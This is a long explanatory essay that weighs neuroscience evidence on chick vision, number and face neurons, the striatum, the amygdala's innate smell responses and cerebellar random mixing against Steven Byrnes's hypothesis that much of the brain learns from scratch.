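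The IMM fits Byrnes's account because it acquires a useful memory through experience. McCabe also links processes in the IMM to a predisposition that doesn't depend on specific experience, though, so learning and predispositions may not be fully separated between regions. The other two regions are harder to fit into his account, since neither is in the brainstem or hypothalamus, and some anatomists group the lateral septum with the striatum. If these regions can recognise a hen or a living thing without having learned to, they don't learn from scratch. But the evidence shows only that they are active when the chick sees such things. Both are closely connected with the hypothalamus, and the recognition could happen elsewhere and be signalled to them.

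Whichever region is responsible, chicks show how a specific attachment can develop from crude signals. A chick's rough preference for things with a hen's head and neck keeps it near its mother while it learns what she looks like. The chick ends up attached to one particular hen, whose appearance its genes could not have encoded.

### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

A chick can feed itself from the first day and doesn't need a parent, so experimenters can control everything it sees. Justin Wood and colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and move them to chambers with screens for walls. In one experiment, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object that rotated through a 60° range. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new range of angles and another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object for all 11 new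 ranges, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object did.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) asked whether an artificial network could learn as much as a chick from the same experience. They built the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated chick around it, and recorded what the chick would see. They then trained vision transformers on the recordings. These networks divide each picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, without assuming that neighbouring patches belong together.

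The networks received no labels during this training. They turned each frame *t* into a list of numbers, *z*ₜ, and adjusted their weights to reduce

loss = −log { [exp(sim(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*ₜ, *z*ₖ)/τ) }

Here sim measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other frames in the batch. The loss falls when a frame's list resembles those of the next two frames and differs from the rest. Images that follow each other within about 300 milliseconds usually show the same thing, so this method can use timing where other training methods use labels.

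Networks of all four sizes recognized the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the other three. The training set had 80,000 images at ten frames per second, or only about two and a quarter hours of looking, but the networks went through it 100 times. So a general-purpose learner can extract a lot from a single object. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* calls what chicks do in such conditions "one-shot" visual learning, but the term refers to the single object, which is seen in an enormous number of views.

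The comparison favoured the networks in one respect. To get an answer from them, Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, then tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range before testing. The result therefore shows that the networks' training made the necessary information available. It doesn't show how a chick learns to use such information, or that a chick's pallium starts out as blank as the networks did.

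### Objects that go out of sight

Wood's group has also studied object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when they are hidden. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. Then two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room, and the object moved behind one of them. During the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen. In a harder version, a screen slid over to cover the object and carried it back to one side. Seven of the eight still chose correctly.

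In the second experiment, four chicks grew up watching an object go behind a screen and reappear from behind the same one. For four others, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen. This second pattern was just as predictable as the first, and each chick saw thousands of these events. In the test, however, all eight went to the screen that the object had gone behind.

The groups were tiny, but each of the first eight chicks completed more than 700 trials, and the effects were large. The second experiment can be explained without object permanence, since a chick that just goes to where it last saw its companion would behave the same way. That rule doesn't explain the harder version of the first experiment, in which the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room.

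Byrnes discusses the study in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* and takes its results at face value. He thinks that the chick's learning system might be strongly biased towards continuous motion, or that retinal waves might have trained it inside the egg. He leans towards a third explanation, in which the behaviour comes from an innate procedure in the superior colliculus (called the optic tectum in birds):

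1. For every point in the visual field, the midbrain keeps an estimate of how likely it is that something worth approaching is there.
2. New visual signals update the estimate.
3. When the image at that point moves, the estimate moves with it.
4. The animal approaches the place with the highest estimate.

This procedure would work only in a world where hidden things stay put, but it contains no belief about objects that later learning would have to undo. It could also explain the harder test, because the estimate would move with a screen that slides away. But the chicks remembered the right screen for about a minute while free to walk around, so the midbrain would need to adjust the estimate for the chick's own movements. Byrnes couldn't confirm that the superior colliculus does this even for eye movements.

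Another finding seems to count against Byrnes's view. Wood and colleagues mention earlier work in which chicks that grew up with objects that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence. An innate procedure shouldn't depend on seeing smooth motion during rearing. Byrnes could reply that smooth motion also matters for object recognition, so these chicks never learned to recognize the object properly and had less reason to look for it.

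Wood and colleagues prefer the explanation based on retinal waves. A wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, so an embryo's first visual input already behaves a little like an object. They suggest that the brain learns from the waves and that a critical period then makes what it learned hard to change. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated chick retinal waves. The early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines. Later layers grouped pictures of unfamiliar objects by shape, whereas untrained networks grouped them by colour.

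The result for edges supports the idea that waves can prepare a visual system. The result for shape is weaker evidence, because simulated waves presumably don't vary in colour, so training on them would do little to teach a network to use colour. A network that groups objects by shape is also far from being able to predict that a hidden object will stay where it is.

These experiments complicate the idea that chicks are simply fast learners. In four days they learned to recognize an object well enough to seek it out, but learned nothing detectable from thousands of examples of it changing places. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether thousands of examples over four days is a lot or a little. Either the chick's learning system learns some things much more readily than others, or the choice of screen came from a part of the brain that wasn't learning at all, and the hypothesis allows both.

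### Neurons tuned to number and faces

The most difficult findings for Byrnes come from recordings in the pallium itself. *Number neurons in the nidopallium of young domestic chicks* (Kobylkov, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 471 neurons in 12 chicks. The neurons were in the caudolateral nidopallium, whose functions resemble those of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. The chicks watched a screen that showed between one and five red dots. Some pictures kept the size of each dot fixed, and others kept the total area or total perimeter fixed, so a neuron couldn't track number just by responding to the amount of red.

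Of the 471 neurons, 53 (11%) responded to number regardless of the type of picture. In shuffled data, only about 1% passed the same test. Other studies found similar proportions in adult monkeys (14%) and crows (12%) that had no training with numbers. Kobylkov and colleagues suggest that a sense of number may be inborn.

But these chicks were 8 to 12 days old and had lived in the light for 14 hours a day. They had also spent several days getting used to the dot pictures. "Numerically naive" here means that nobody had trained them to distinguish numbers. Kobylkov and colleagues accept that the chicks could have learned something just by looking.

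The tuning was also less precise than the term "number neurons" suggests. Only nine of the 53 neurons clearly distinguished their preferred number from the next one, and 33 preferred either one or five, the smallest and largest numbers in the experiment. A neuron that simply fires more as the number of dots rises would appear to prefer five. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* notes that some researchers emphasize neurons of this simpler kind.

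Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, excluded earlier visual experience by testing chicks that had hatched in the dark and never seen anything. Each chick could approach either of two screens, one that always showed the same number of dots, four or twelve, and one that switched between four and twelve. The size and spacing of the dots varied on both screens. Over five minutes, the 45 females spent more time near the constant number and the 41 males near the changing one. Lorenzi and colleagues had predicted this difference because male chicks are more attracted to novelty. The preferences were modest, and the result for males only just reached significance.

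They then showed other chicks one type of display each and measured the activity of a gene called *c-fos*, which rises in neurons that have recently been firing a lot. This activity depended on the display in several parts of the pallium, including the counterpart of the primary visual cortex and the area with the number neurons. In the latter area, the statistical evidence was borderline, and the article is inconsistent about whether a changing number raised or lowered the activity.

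Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that chicks notice number before they have any visual experience, and that their pallium carries information about it within days. Byrnes could reply in several ways:

- The tuning could be accidental, as it is in untrained artificial networks. But a chick that chooses between screens on its first look must already have some way to use the information.
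- The pallium could receive the information from the midbrain. Kobylkov and colleagues cite indirect evidence that structures below the cortex make rough judgments of quantity in humans, birds and zebrafish.
- The chick could have learned in the egg. Retinal waves might help it to separate one blob from another, though nobody has shown that they teach it to compare four with twelve.

The midbrain reply is most plausible for the chicks' choices, because nobody has tested whether those choices require the pallium. The preference Lorenzi and colleagues found also isn't obviously useful to a chick, though judging numbers could be. Chicks stay close to companions for warmth and safety, so they might benefit from telling a larger group from a smaller one.

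In a later study, *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (2024), Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues looked for neurons tuned to faces. They kept six chicks from seeing any face, including their own reflections, and the carers wore black masks. At 8 to 12 days old, the chicks saw three dots arranged like two eyes and a beak, the same pattern upside down, three dots in a line, and various single features. Of 540 neurons in the same area as before, 43 responded most strongly to the face-like pattern, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

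Learning doesn't explain this well, because the chicks saw the upside-down pattern about as often as the upright one. A general liking for top-heavy patterns doesn't explain it either, since the neurons responded less to the line of dots, which was equally top-heavy. But 33 neurons preferred the upside-down face and another 33 preferred the line, and the gap between 33 and 43 is small enough to be chance. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the area is specially prepared for faces. The neurons' combined activity is better evidence, because it distinguished the upright face from the other patterns.

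Here too, the signal may come from elsewhere. The area receives a lot of visual input through the bird's superior colliculus, and about a third of the face neurons had their longest selective response after the picture disappeared. Kobylkov and colleagues suggest that a face detector lower in the brain may drive the face neurons, but say that only recordings from that region in inexperienced chicks could confirm this.

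Experimenters could test these replies by silencing parts of the pallium in dark-hatched chicks and repeating the choice between constant and changing numbers. If the chicks chose as before, the ability would not depend on those parts. If the chicks lost their preference but could still see and move normally, experimenters could then disrupt the retinal waves in other embryos. If the preference needed the pallium but survived the loss of the waves, that would be strong evidence that the pallium has an ability it never learned.

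## The striatum and the amygdala

Byrnes's account of values relies heavily on the striatum because he places most of his learned predictors there and in closely related structures, including parts of the amygdala. If some responses in these areas were innate, genes would have some direct influence on the system through which, on his account, thoughts come to motivate people.

### How the striatum releases and suppresses actions

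The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that influence which movements an animal makes and how vigorously it makes them. The striatum receives signals from most of the cortex and from the thalamus. The great majority of its cells are medium spiny neurons, which receive many of these signals on small spines along their branches.

Medium spiny neurons affect movement by inhibiting other cells. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which inhibits movement circuits elsewhere. Medium spiny neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, D1, silence these output cells, which allows a movement. Those with another type, D2, act through intermediate cells to make the output cells fire more, which suppresses movement. *Neurotransmitters, Cell Types, and Circuit Mechanisms of Motor Skill Learning* calls these routes the direct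 and indirect pathways. Basal ganglia output can go through the thalamus to the motor cortex or to movement circuits in the midbrain and brainstem.

Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the striatum. In the standard theory, much of this dopamine signals an error in predicting reward:

δ = reward received − reward expected

A synapse then changes by

Δ*w* = η × *e* × δ

where η is the speed of learning and *e* is 1 if the synapse was active just beforehand and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose a rat presses a lever for the first time and gets food it didn't expect. With δ at 1 and η at 0.1, the synapses that helped to produce the press get stronger by 0.1. Once the rat fully expects the food, δ is 0 and nothing changes. If the food stops coming, δ is −1 and the same synapses weaken. (This is the rule for D1 cells. In D2 cells it seems to run roughly in reverse.)

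There is good evidence that activity in these pathways can cause learning. In *Opponent and bidirectional control of movement velocity in the basal ganglia*, researchers stimulated one pathway or the other while animals were moving, and the animals' movements became faster or slower. The change built up over many trials and continued after the stimulation ended. Drugs that block dopamine eliminated it. By itself this isn't much support for Byrnes, because speed is a single quantity and he allows innate circuits to contain adjustable quantities too.

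### Is there one striatal algorithm?

Byrnes includes the lateral septum and part of the amygdala in an "extended striatum". Drawing on the anatomists Lennart Heimer and Larry Swanson, he says it all begins as a single structure in the embryo. He therefore suggests that all of it may run a similar learning algorithm, which he thinks does a kind of short-term prediction.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he acknowledges that little work exists on this idea. He tells readers not to expect a literature review on "striatal uniformity" and says he seems to be the first person to have written the term down. His main evidence is that, as far as he knows, every part of the extended striatum has medium spiny neurons.

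Like the argument from cortical uniformity, this one doesn't show that the starting connections are uninformative. It also has less research behind it than cortical uniformity, which neuroscientists have debated for decades. But the broad definition makes the hypothesis easier to test. For example, the chick's unlearned preference for lifelike motion involves the lateral septum, which Byrnes has explicitly included among the regions that learn from scratch.

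### Where a rat keeps a learned skill

The rats needed their motor cortex to learn a timed lever press but not to perform it afterwards, so they must have stored the skill somewhere else. Much of it appears to be in the dorsolateral striatum, the part of the striatum that deals with movement and sensation from the body.

In *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills* (Dhawale, Wolff and Ko, 2021), rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Over about a month, each rat developed its own routine of extra movements to fill the time between presses. The researchers recorded from the basal ganglia of trained rats and also damaged parts of the region. Rats that lost the dorsolateral striatum lost their routines and went back to the simple presses they had used early in training.

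Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, destroyed the same region, the dorsolateral striatum, before training. Normal rats needed about 18,600 attempts on average to master the task. None of the rats with the damage had mastered it after 30,000, and those that continued past 60,000 still failed. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum slowed the early stages of learning but didn't prevent it.

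The two main inputs to the region had different roles. Silencing the motor cortex neurons that project to it prevented learning, even though the method reached only about half of them. It did not affect a skill that a rat had already learned. Silencing the input from the thalamus wiped out the learned routine and prevented the rat from relearning it. Wolff and colleagues also applied ZIP, a drug that reverses the strengthening of synapses, to the dorsolateral striatum. This disrupted performance, which suggests that part of the memory is there. ZIP probably acts on several enzymes, so this result is less specific than the others.

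Genes could not have specified a rat's individual routine for waiting 700 milliseconds, so the striatum clearly acquires detailed content during life. The rats with brain damage could still walk and press the lever in ways typical of their species, which also fits Byrnes's account. Wolff suggests in Neuroscience News' *Dancing Rats Show How the Brain Learns* that simpler parts of the brain, like the brainstem, could produce such movements.

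In *Dissociating the contributions of sensorimotor striatum*, researchers trained rats to perform the same sequence of movements either by following cues or automatically. Damage to the striatum slowed both versions but disrupted the order of the movements only in the automatic one. The striatum therefore seems to matter most for order when no external cues supply it. It also matters for the order of one sequence that rodents don't have to be taught.

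### The order of grooming

A grooming mouse often goes through a fixed series of up to 25 movements. It makes five to ten quick, elliptical strokes around its nose, then a few strokes with one paw that reach almost to the eye. It then makes large strokes with both paws, usually over the ears, and finally turns and licks its flank. Berridge, Aldridge and colleagues (2005) report in *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice* that this chain occurs over ten thousand times as often as it would if the mouse combined the same movements at random. Rats, hamsters, guinea pigs and squirrels have their own versions with the same four phases.

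Rats with damage to the striatum can still make all these movements, but they can't complete the chain properly. About 40% of the striatal neurons recorded in rats carried some information about the sequence. *Sensory Processing in the Dorsolateral Striatum* reports that most of the active neurons seemed to track the whole chain rather than a particular stroke.

Berridge and colleagues also tested whether more dopamine would make the chain more rigid. They compared 12 normal mice with 12 mutants whose striatum had 170% of the usual dopamine level outside its cells. Both groups were about equally likely to make minor mistakes, such as skipping a phase or adding an extra lick. But after a mistake, the mutants were about 50% more likely to resume the chain and finish with the flank. If each movement simply triggered the next, a mistake should have broken the chain in both groups. Berridge and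 colleagues infer that the brain keeps track of the pattern as a whole. The mutation may also have raised dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, so the experiment doesn't prove that the striatum does this tracking.

The striatum might only be helping to carry out a grooming pattern that the brainstem stores. If so, the fact that an innate behaviour depends on the striatum for its order is a less serious problem for Byrnes than it looks. Rodents still show grooming patterns after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, and *Programmed Grooming after 30 Years of Study* concludes that the brainstem generates these patterns while the basal ganglia modulate them. In *Dissociable roles of central striatum and anterior lateral motor area*, Corbit, Piantadosi and colleagues could start grooming by activating the central striatum, but they got only short fragments, so something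 else must normally keep the behaviour going.

The brainstem therefore probably holds the movements and at least a rough order, and the striatum makes the animal more likely to finish the sequence. This doesn't fully remove the problem for Byrnes's hypothesis, because helping an animal finish a useful sequence is itself useful, and by his definition the striatum must have learned to do it.

Grooming takes up as much as 30–50% of a rodent's daily activity, so an adult striatum has received signals from the brainstem's grooming chains many thousands of times. It could have learned to predict each phase from the one before, and then to support the next. Nobody has shown that it learns this, and the studies of damage and dopamine described here used animals that had been grooming for weeks. A better test would be to remove the striatum, or block its plasticity, before an animal's first complete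 chain. Guinea pigs might be the best subjects because they are so mature at birth. If an untrained striatum already improved the order of those first chains, it would be contributing something it had not learned.

### Eating and fear in the nucleus accumbens

Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge reported in 2001 that using a drug to quiet neurons near the front of a rat's accumbens shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, made the rat eat. Using the drug near the back made the rat kick bedding forward with its paws, as wild rodents do to fend off a snake. The researchers hadn't trained the rats to do either.

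The drug works by turning neurons off, so the active accumbens must normally restrain eating and defence. The innate programs for these behaviours could therefore be in the hypothalamus and brainstem, to which the accumbens sends signals, rather than in the accumbens itself. The map also changes with the surroundings. Reynolds and Berridge found in 2008 that the zone for eating grew when rats were in a familiar, comfortable place, and the zone for fear grew when they were in a bright, noisy one.

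If Byrnes is right that genes fix where each predictor sends its output, something like this map must exist, so finding it doesn't count against his hypothesis. Artificially switching a group of neurons on or off reveals where its output goes, but not how those neurons came to switch on or off in ordinary life. We would need to know that to tell whether the accumbens had to learn.

The tail of the striatum provides a clearer case, because researchers have separated an animal's first reaction from what follows. William Menegas and colleagues reported in 2018 that the dopamine fibres there respond to new or intense stimuli and don't signal reward. When they destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail, mice still backed away from a threatening object at first, but they didn't go on avoiding it as normal mice do. The initial retreat must therefore come from somewhere else, and the dopamine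 seems to reinforce the avoidance afterwards. This is very close to what Byrnes would predict, with an innate alarm in the midbrain that trains a learner in the striatum. A threat response in the striatum may therefore seem innate when the innate part is the teaching signal.

### The amygdala is not one structure

Early anatomists grouped the nuclei of the amygdala together because they lie close together. The basolateral and cortical nuclei develop with the cortex, while the central nucleus develops with the striatum. The medial nucleus has a more mixed origin. Byrnes calls the amygdala a "heterogeneous mish-mosh" and says he is quite confident that many parts of it, including the central nucleus, learn from scratch.

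Activating neurons in the amygdala's central nucleus can make a mouse hunt. When Wenfei Han and colleagues did this with light in 2017, the mice pursued and bit both insects and artificial prey. Separate connections controlled pursuit and biting. One went to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area, and drove pursuit. The other went to the reticular formation in the brainstem and controlled the neck and jaw muscles used to bite. Damage to the first connection impaired pursuit, and damage to the second impaired biting.

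As with the accumbens, this shows where the central nucleus's outputs lead. The movements of the chase and the bite could be stored in the regions the two connections reach, while the central nucleus triggers them. The result would count against Byrnes's view only if the nucleus could recognize a cricket as prey without having learned to. The midbrain might recognize the cricket first and train the central nucleus to predict that response, as in Marblestone's example of the flinch and the spider.

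### Unlearned responses to smells

The evidence for smell goes beyond outputs. Mice avoid the odour of a fox even if they have never met one, and they are attracted to some other odours without training. Cory Root and colleagues reported in 2014 that these reactions depend on the cortical amygdala. When they silenced its input from the olfactory bulb, where smell signals first enter the brain, mice lost their innate attraction and aversion. They also labelled the cortical amygdala neurons that an odour had activated, and later switched on the same neurons with light. The mice then behaved as if they could smell the odour.

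This is the most direct conflict with the hypothesis in this part of the brain. The cortical amygdala belongs to the cortex in Byrnes's broad sense, the behaviour is useful, and the mouse hasn't had a chance to learn about foxes. The region also does more than release a movement, since it has to treat fox odour differently from a pleasant odour on first encounter, or at least pass on the difference intact.

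In 2017, Giuliano Iurilli and Sandeep Robert Datta recorded from neurons in the cortical amygdala, in what Datta Lab's *How are Odors Linked to Innate Behaviors?* (2017) describes as the first systematic recordings from the region in living animals. The neurons showed no preference for good or bad smells, according to a commentary, *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017). Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* reports that they encoded odours in much the same way as neurons in the piriform cortex, which handles learned smells. This was surprising because the wiring of the cortical amygdala had seemed to explain its role in innate responses to smell. Fibres from the olfactory bulb spread widely across the piriform cortex, but they end in particular patches of the cortical amygdala that are similar from mouse to mouse, so one might have expected some neurons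 there to respond to bad smells and others to good ones.

This makes Root's result harder to explain, although the region's resemblance to ordinary smell cortex seems to help Byrnes. If the code were random in each mouse, genes couldn't have connected it to the right responses, and the mouse would have to learn which pattern meant "fox". Since it doesn't have to, the combined activity of many neurons must have some regularity across mice. Neurobriefs (2026), a science blog, reports later work in mice in which stimulating the front of the region drove avoidance and stimulating the back drove approach. A coarse gradient like that is one candidate for the regularity, because genes could set it up without specifying individual connections.

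### Byrnes's search for another route

Byrnes discusses the conflict in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023), although he focuses on the medial amygdala and doesn't mention the cortical nucleus by name. His theory requires smell signals to reach the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through any region that learns from scratch. The olfactory bulb would be a good start to such a route. Each of its relay cells receives signals from only one type of odour receptor, and the arrangement is similar between individuals, so a predator's urine should excite the same cells in every mouse. But he had trouble finding where the signals go after the bulb.

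The known routes to the hypothalamus mostly run through the wrong regions. BrainFacts' *Image of the Week* shows a cell in the medial amygdala that passes scent information to the hypothalamus. Fred Hutch's *Our Research* describes tracing experiments in mice that found neurons in the olfactory cortex indirectly upstream of the hypothalamic cells that control appetite.

Byrnes did find a 2018 study by Cristina Russo and colleagues that reported a direct connection from the bulb to the hypothalamus in rats. But it seemed to concern hunger rather than predators or mates, and one sentence in the paper appeared to deny that such a connection was known. He considered three possibilities, which can overlap, and gave odds for each:

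- 60% that closer study would lead him to move the medial amygdala into the Steering Subsystem
- 50% that Russo and colleagues were right about direct connections to the hypothalamus or brainstem
- 20% that the answer was something else

One of the ideas he has since added involves the necklace glomeruli, an unusual part of the rodent olfactory bulb whose inputs seem suited to detecting predators and pheromones. They send signals to the medial septum and diagonal band, which he already places on the steering side. In August 2024 he reported a second study, from 2012, that claims a direct route to the hypothalamus.

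Extra routes like these would help Byrnes explain some innate reactions to smells, but not why mice lose such reactions when the cortical amygdala loses its input. If a direct route were enough, the mice in Root's experiment should have kept avoiding the fox odour. Byrnes could reply that the silencing disrupted smell more generally, or that the direct route needs support from the amygdala, but he would need evidence for either claim.

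He also wonders whether striatum-like areas such as the medial amygdala might start out as simple relays that pass each input to a matching output, and only later change through learning. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus would then determine what each smell means. But if a relay correctly passes on "fox" from the first day, its output is useful before it has learned anything. The suggestion therefore keeps the anatomical boundary only by giving up the definition of learning from scratch for these areas.

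### What moving a nucleus would cost

Changing the boundary is legitimate if there is a reason for it besides the awkward finding. Byrnes had put the medial amygdala on the learning side by extrapolating from its neighbours, which he admits was risky. Studies of mouse embryos give some independent support for moving it. They found that some of its neurons migrate there from the developing hypothalamus and the adjoining preoptic area, so it might well have functions like those of the hypothalamus.

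But the move would weaken Byrnes's argument about the striatum, because he describes the medial amygdala as striatum-like. If a striatum-like nucleus can be full of innate instructions, then resemblance to the striatum is no longer a good sign that a region learns from scratch, and that resemblance is most of the evidence for striatal uniformity.

The cortical amygdala would be harder to reclassify. It develops with the cortex, and its neurons encode smells much as those in the piriform cortex do. The only obvious reason to do so is that it takes part in innate behaviour, but reclassifying regions for that reason would make the hypothesis true by definition. It is better to count it as an exception, since Byrnes allows for a few and a small nucleus hardly changes how much of the brain he says learns from scratch. The neocortex, caudate and putamen would still be classed as learning from scratch,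 so evidence about them could still count against the hypothesis.

The innate pathway for fox odour through the cortical amygdala shows that a piece of cortex can carry a useful, unlearned signal, which the strict form of the hypothesis rules out. But it is a fairly special exception. Smells have their own receptors and learned concepts don't, so this example doesn't show that genes could wire up a pathway for friendship.

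## The cerebellum and the argument from random mixing of inputs

If a brain region first mixes its inputs at random, genes can't preset the next stage to do something useful, because the meaning of each mixed signal isn't determined in advance. Byrnes thinks this happens in the cerebellum and in parts of the cortex. His argument from uniformity didn't rule out useful initial content, since regions could share a learning algorithm and still start with such content. Random mixing would rule it out, and would also explain why natural selection hasn't supplied it, however much an animal might benefit.

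### How the cerebellum learns

Signals enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres, which carry information about sensations, planned movements and, in humans, much of what the neocortex is doing. These fibres connect to granule cells, tiny neurons that each receive input from only four or five mossy fibres. Humans have about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Their axons, called parallel fibres, run to large neurons called Purkinje cells. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, estimate that a human Purkinje cell receives about a million parallel-fibre synapses.

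Each Purkinje cell also receives one or sometimes two climbing fibres from the inferior olive, in the brainstem. Climbing fibres fire no more than about three times a second, but their pulses change the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses. Around 1970 David Marr and James Albus separately proposed that this is how the cerebellum learns. In their theory, the granule cells supply a huge variety of input combinations, the climbing fibre signals an error, and the Purkinje cell learns which combinations come just before the error.

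The theory explains eyeblink conditioning well. An animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye, which activates climbing fibres. Purkinje cells normally fire 50 to 70 times a second, which inhibits the cerebellar nuclei, the cells that carry the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain. After training, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells fire more slowly shortly before the puff. The nuclei then become active, and the animal blinks in time.

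### Four inputs and thirty granule cells

Suppose there are four mossy fibres, A, B, C and D. A puff follows when A and B are active together, or C and D, but not when A and C are active, or B and D. A Purkinje cell connected directly to the mossy fibres could never learn this. If it responds whenever its total input exceeds a threshold θ, its connection strengths would have to satisfy

*w*_A + *w*_B > θ and *w*_C + *w*_D > θ

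*w*_A + *w*_C < θ and *w*_B + *w*_D < θ

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four strengths sum to more than 2θ. Adding the two in the second line shows that they sum to less than 2θ, so no set of strengths will work.

With 30 granule cells in between, each cell receives two of the four fibres, chosen at random, and fires only when both are active. There are six possible pairs, so on average five cells receive each one. (The chance that no cell receives a given pair is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4%.) The combinations A–B and A–C share half their inputs but activate entirely different granule cells. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation.

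Suppose that exactly five cells respond to A–B, and that their connections to the Purkinje cell start at 0. After each puff, every active connection changes by much the same rule as in the spider example:

Δ*w* = 0.1 × (1 − output)

Three puffs raise the output for A–B to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The cells for C–D learn in the same way, while those for A–C and B–D stay at 0 because no puff follows them. (Real Purkinje cells learn with the opposite sign. Their synapses weaken and they fire less, but the logic is the same.)

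Only the last layer has to learn, and Byrnes suspects this is why the design evolved. Programmers usually train all the layers of an artificial network together using backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. It is unclear whether neurons can do anything similar, though a commenter named Jan told Byrnes that some recent proposals for how they might do so were beginning to make sense.

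### Why the output might have to start out useless

The cells that respond to A–B might be numbers 3, 8, 14, 21 and 27 in one animal and numbers 2, 9, 11, 20 and 28 in its identical twin, so no preset list of connections to the Purkinje cell would work in both. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* concludes that a region with such a layer would have to learn from scratch even under "evolutionary pressure to micromanage the initial parameters".

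Here too, Byrnes claims only local randomness. He gives three reasons to believe in it:

- Random mixing would work well, because sparse random patterns rarely overlap much.
- A genome of under one gigabyte could hardly dictate the exact connections of 50 billion granule cells.
- Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells and has a similar design to the cerebellum.

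The second reason has the same weakness as other arguments from genome size, because a short rule can impose order on any number of cells. The third reason is real evidence, but it comes from an animal without a cerebellum.

The example with 30 cells also shows a limit to the argument, because random mixing hides which inputs are active but not how many. Two active fibres switch on about five granule cells, three switch on about 15, and four switch on all 30. A Purkinje cell with equal, preset connections to every granule cell would therefore respond more strongly as more fibres became active, in every animal and without any learning.

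### The fly's mushroom body

The fly's mushroom body has about 2,200 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. These cells do the same job as granule cells and receive input from neurons that respond to particular odours. In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies. Some types of input were more common than others, but they found no sign that particular types tended to occur together. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (2020), Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues reported that flies can learn to treat arbitrary patterns of input as meaningful cues, as one would expect if the patterns have no fixed meaning beforehand.

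Later work found some order in these inputs. Zheng, Li and colleagues mapped the inputs to 1,356 Kenyon cells from electron microscope images of one fly's entire brain (*Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, 2022). Inputs that respond mainly to food smells converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. The fibres of these inputs end close together, and they connect to more Kenyon cells than expected. Caron and colleagues could easily have missed this bias, because they had pooled single cells from many flies and identified only about half of each cell's inputs. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the real network was worse than a random one at telling odours apart, except when all the signals came through the favoured inputs.

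The visual part of the mushroom body seems to mix order and chance in a similar way. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* finds that individual cells sample their inputs at random, but from a set that is much the same in different brains.

Genes might be able to use the bias towards food, which was concentrated in two of the three main types of Kenyon cell. Each type sends its axons to a different part of the mushroom body. If one type responds more to food smells in every fly, an output neuron that collects signals from that type could receive a crude food signal without any learning. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, and a fly may not need such a signal, because the lateral horn already supports innate responses to smells.

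### Predictable outputs without learning

Even completely random mixing can produce an output that is similar across animals. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from the same mushroom body output neuron in six locusts. For six odours, the average correlation between two locusts' responses was 0.66.

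They then simulated pairs of insects, without learning, with 50 odour inputs connected at random to 2,000 Kenyon cells. When both insects smelled the same odours, the correlation between corresponding Kenyon cells was only 0.06, but the correlation between the output neurons was 0.98. The output neuron added up signals from 1,000 Kenyon cells, so its response depended on how strongly an odour excited the whole population, which was about the same in both insects. The equal connections in the 30-cell example had the same effect on a smaller scale. Adding learning made the simulated insects less alike. Similarly, responses vary less between real flies with a mutation that impairs learning than between normal flies.

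Byrnes writes that nothing can make useful outputs from a random mixture except by learning. That is too strong, because some output neurons of the mushroom body take part in innate behaviour, where a response to the total activity of the neurons that feed them could be useful and the same in every fly. But the total contains much less information than the pattern of activity. Two odours that excite those neurons equally would produce the same total, even if one came from food and the other from a predator. The argument therefore still works against detailed innate content, such as a preset response to one particular combination of inputs.

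A human Purkinje cell adds up inputs from a million synapses, far more than these output neurons do. Gilbert and Rasmussen (2025) go much further than Mittal and colleagues, arguing in *Computational anatomy* that the main computation in each thin strip of the cerebellum's surface follows passively from its anatomy, and that synaptic memory has only a supporting role. They support this with a computer model and expect their view to "polarise opinion". If they were right, the cerebellum might do something useful before learning anything. Their view would be hard to reconcile with the long record of experiments on cerebellar learning, though a circuit could both compute through its anatomy and learn.

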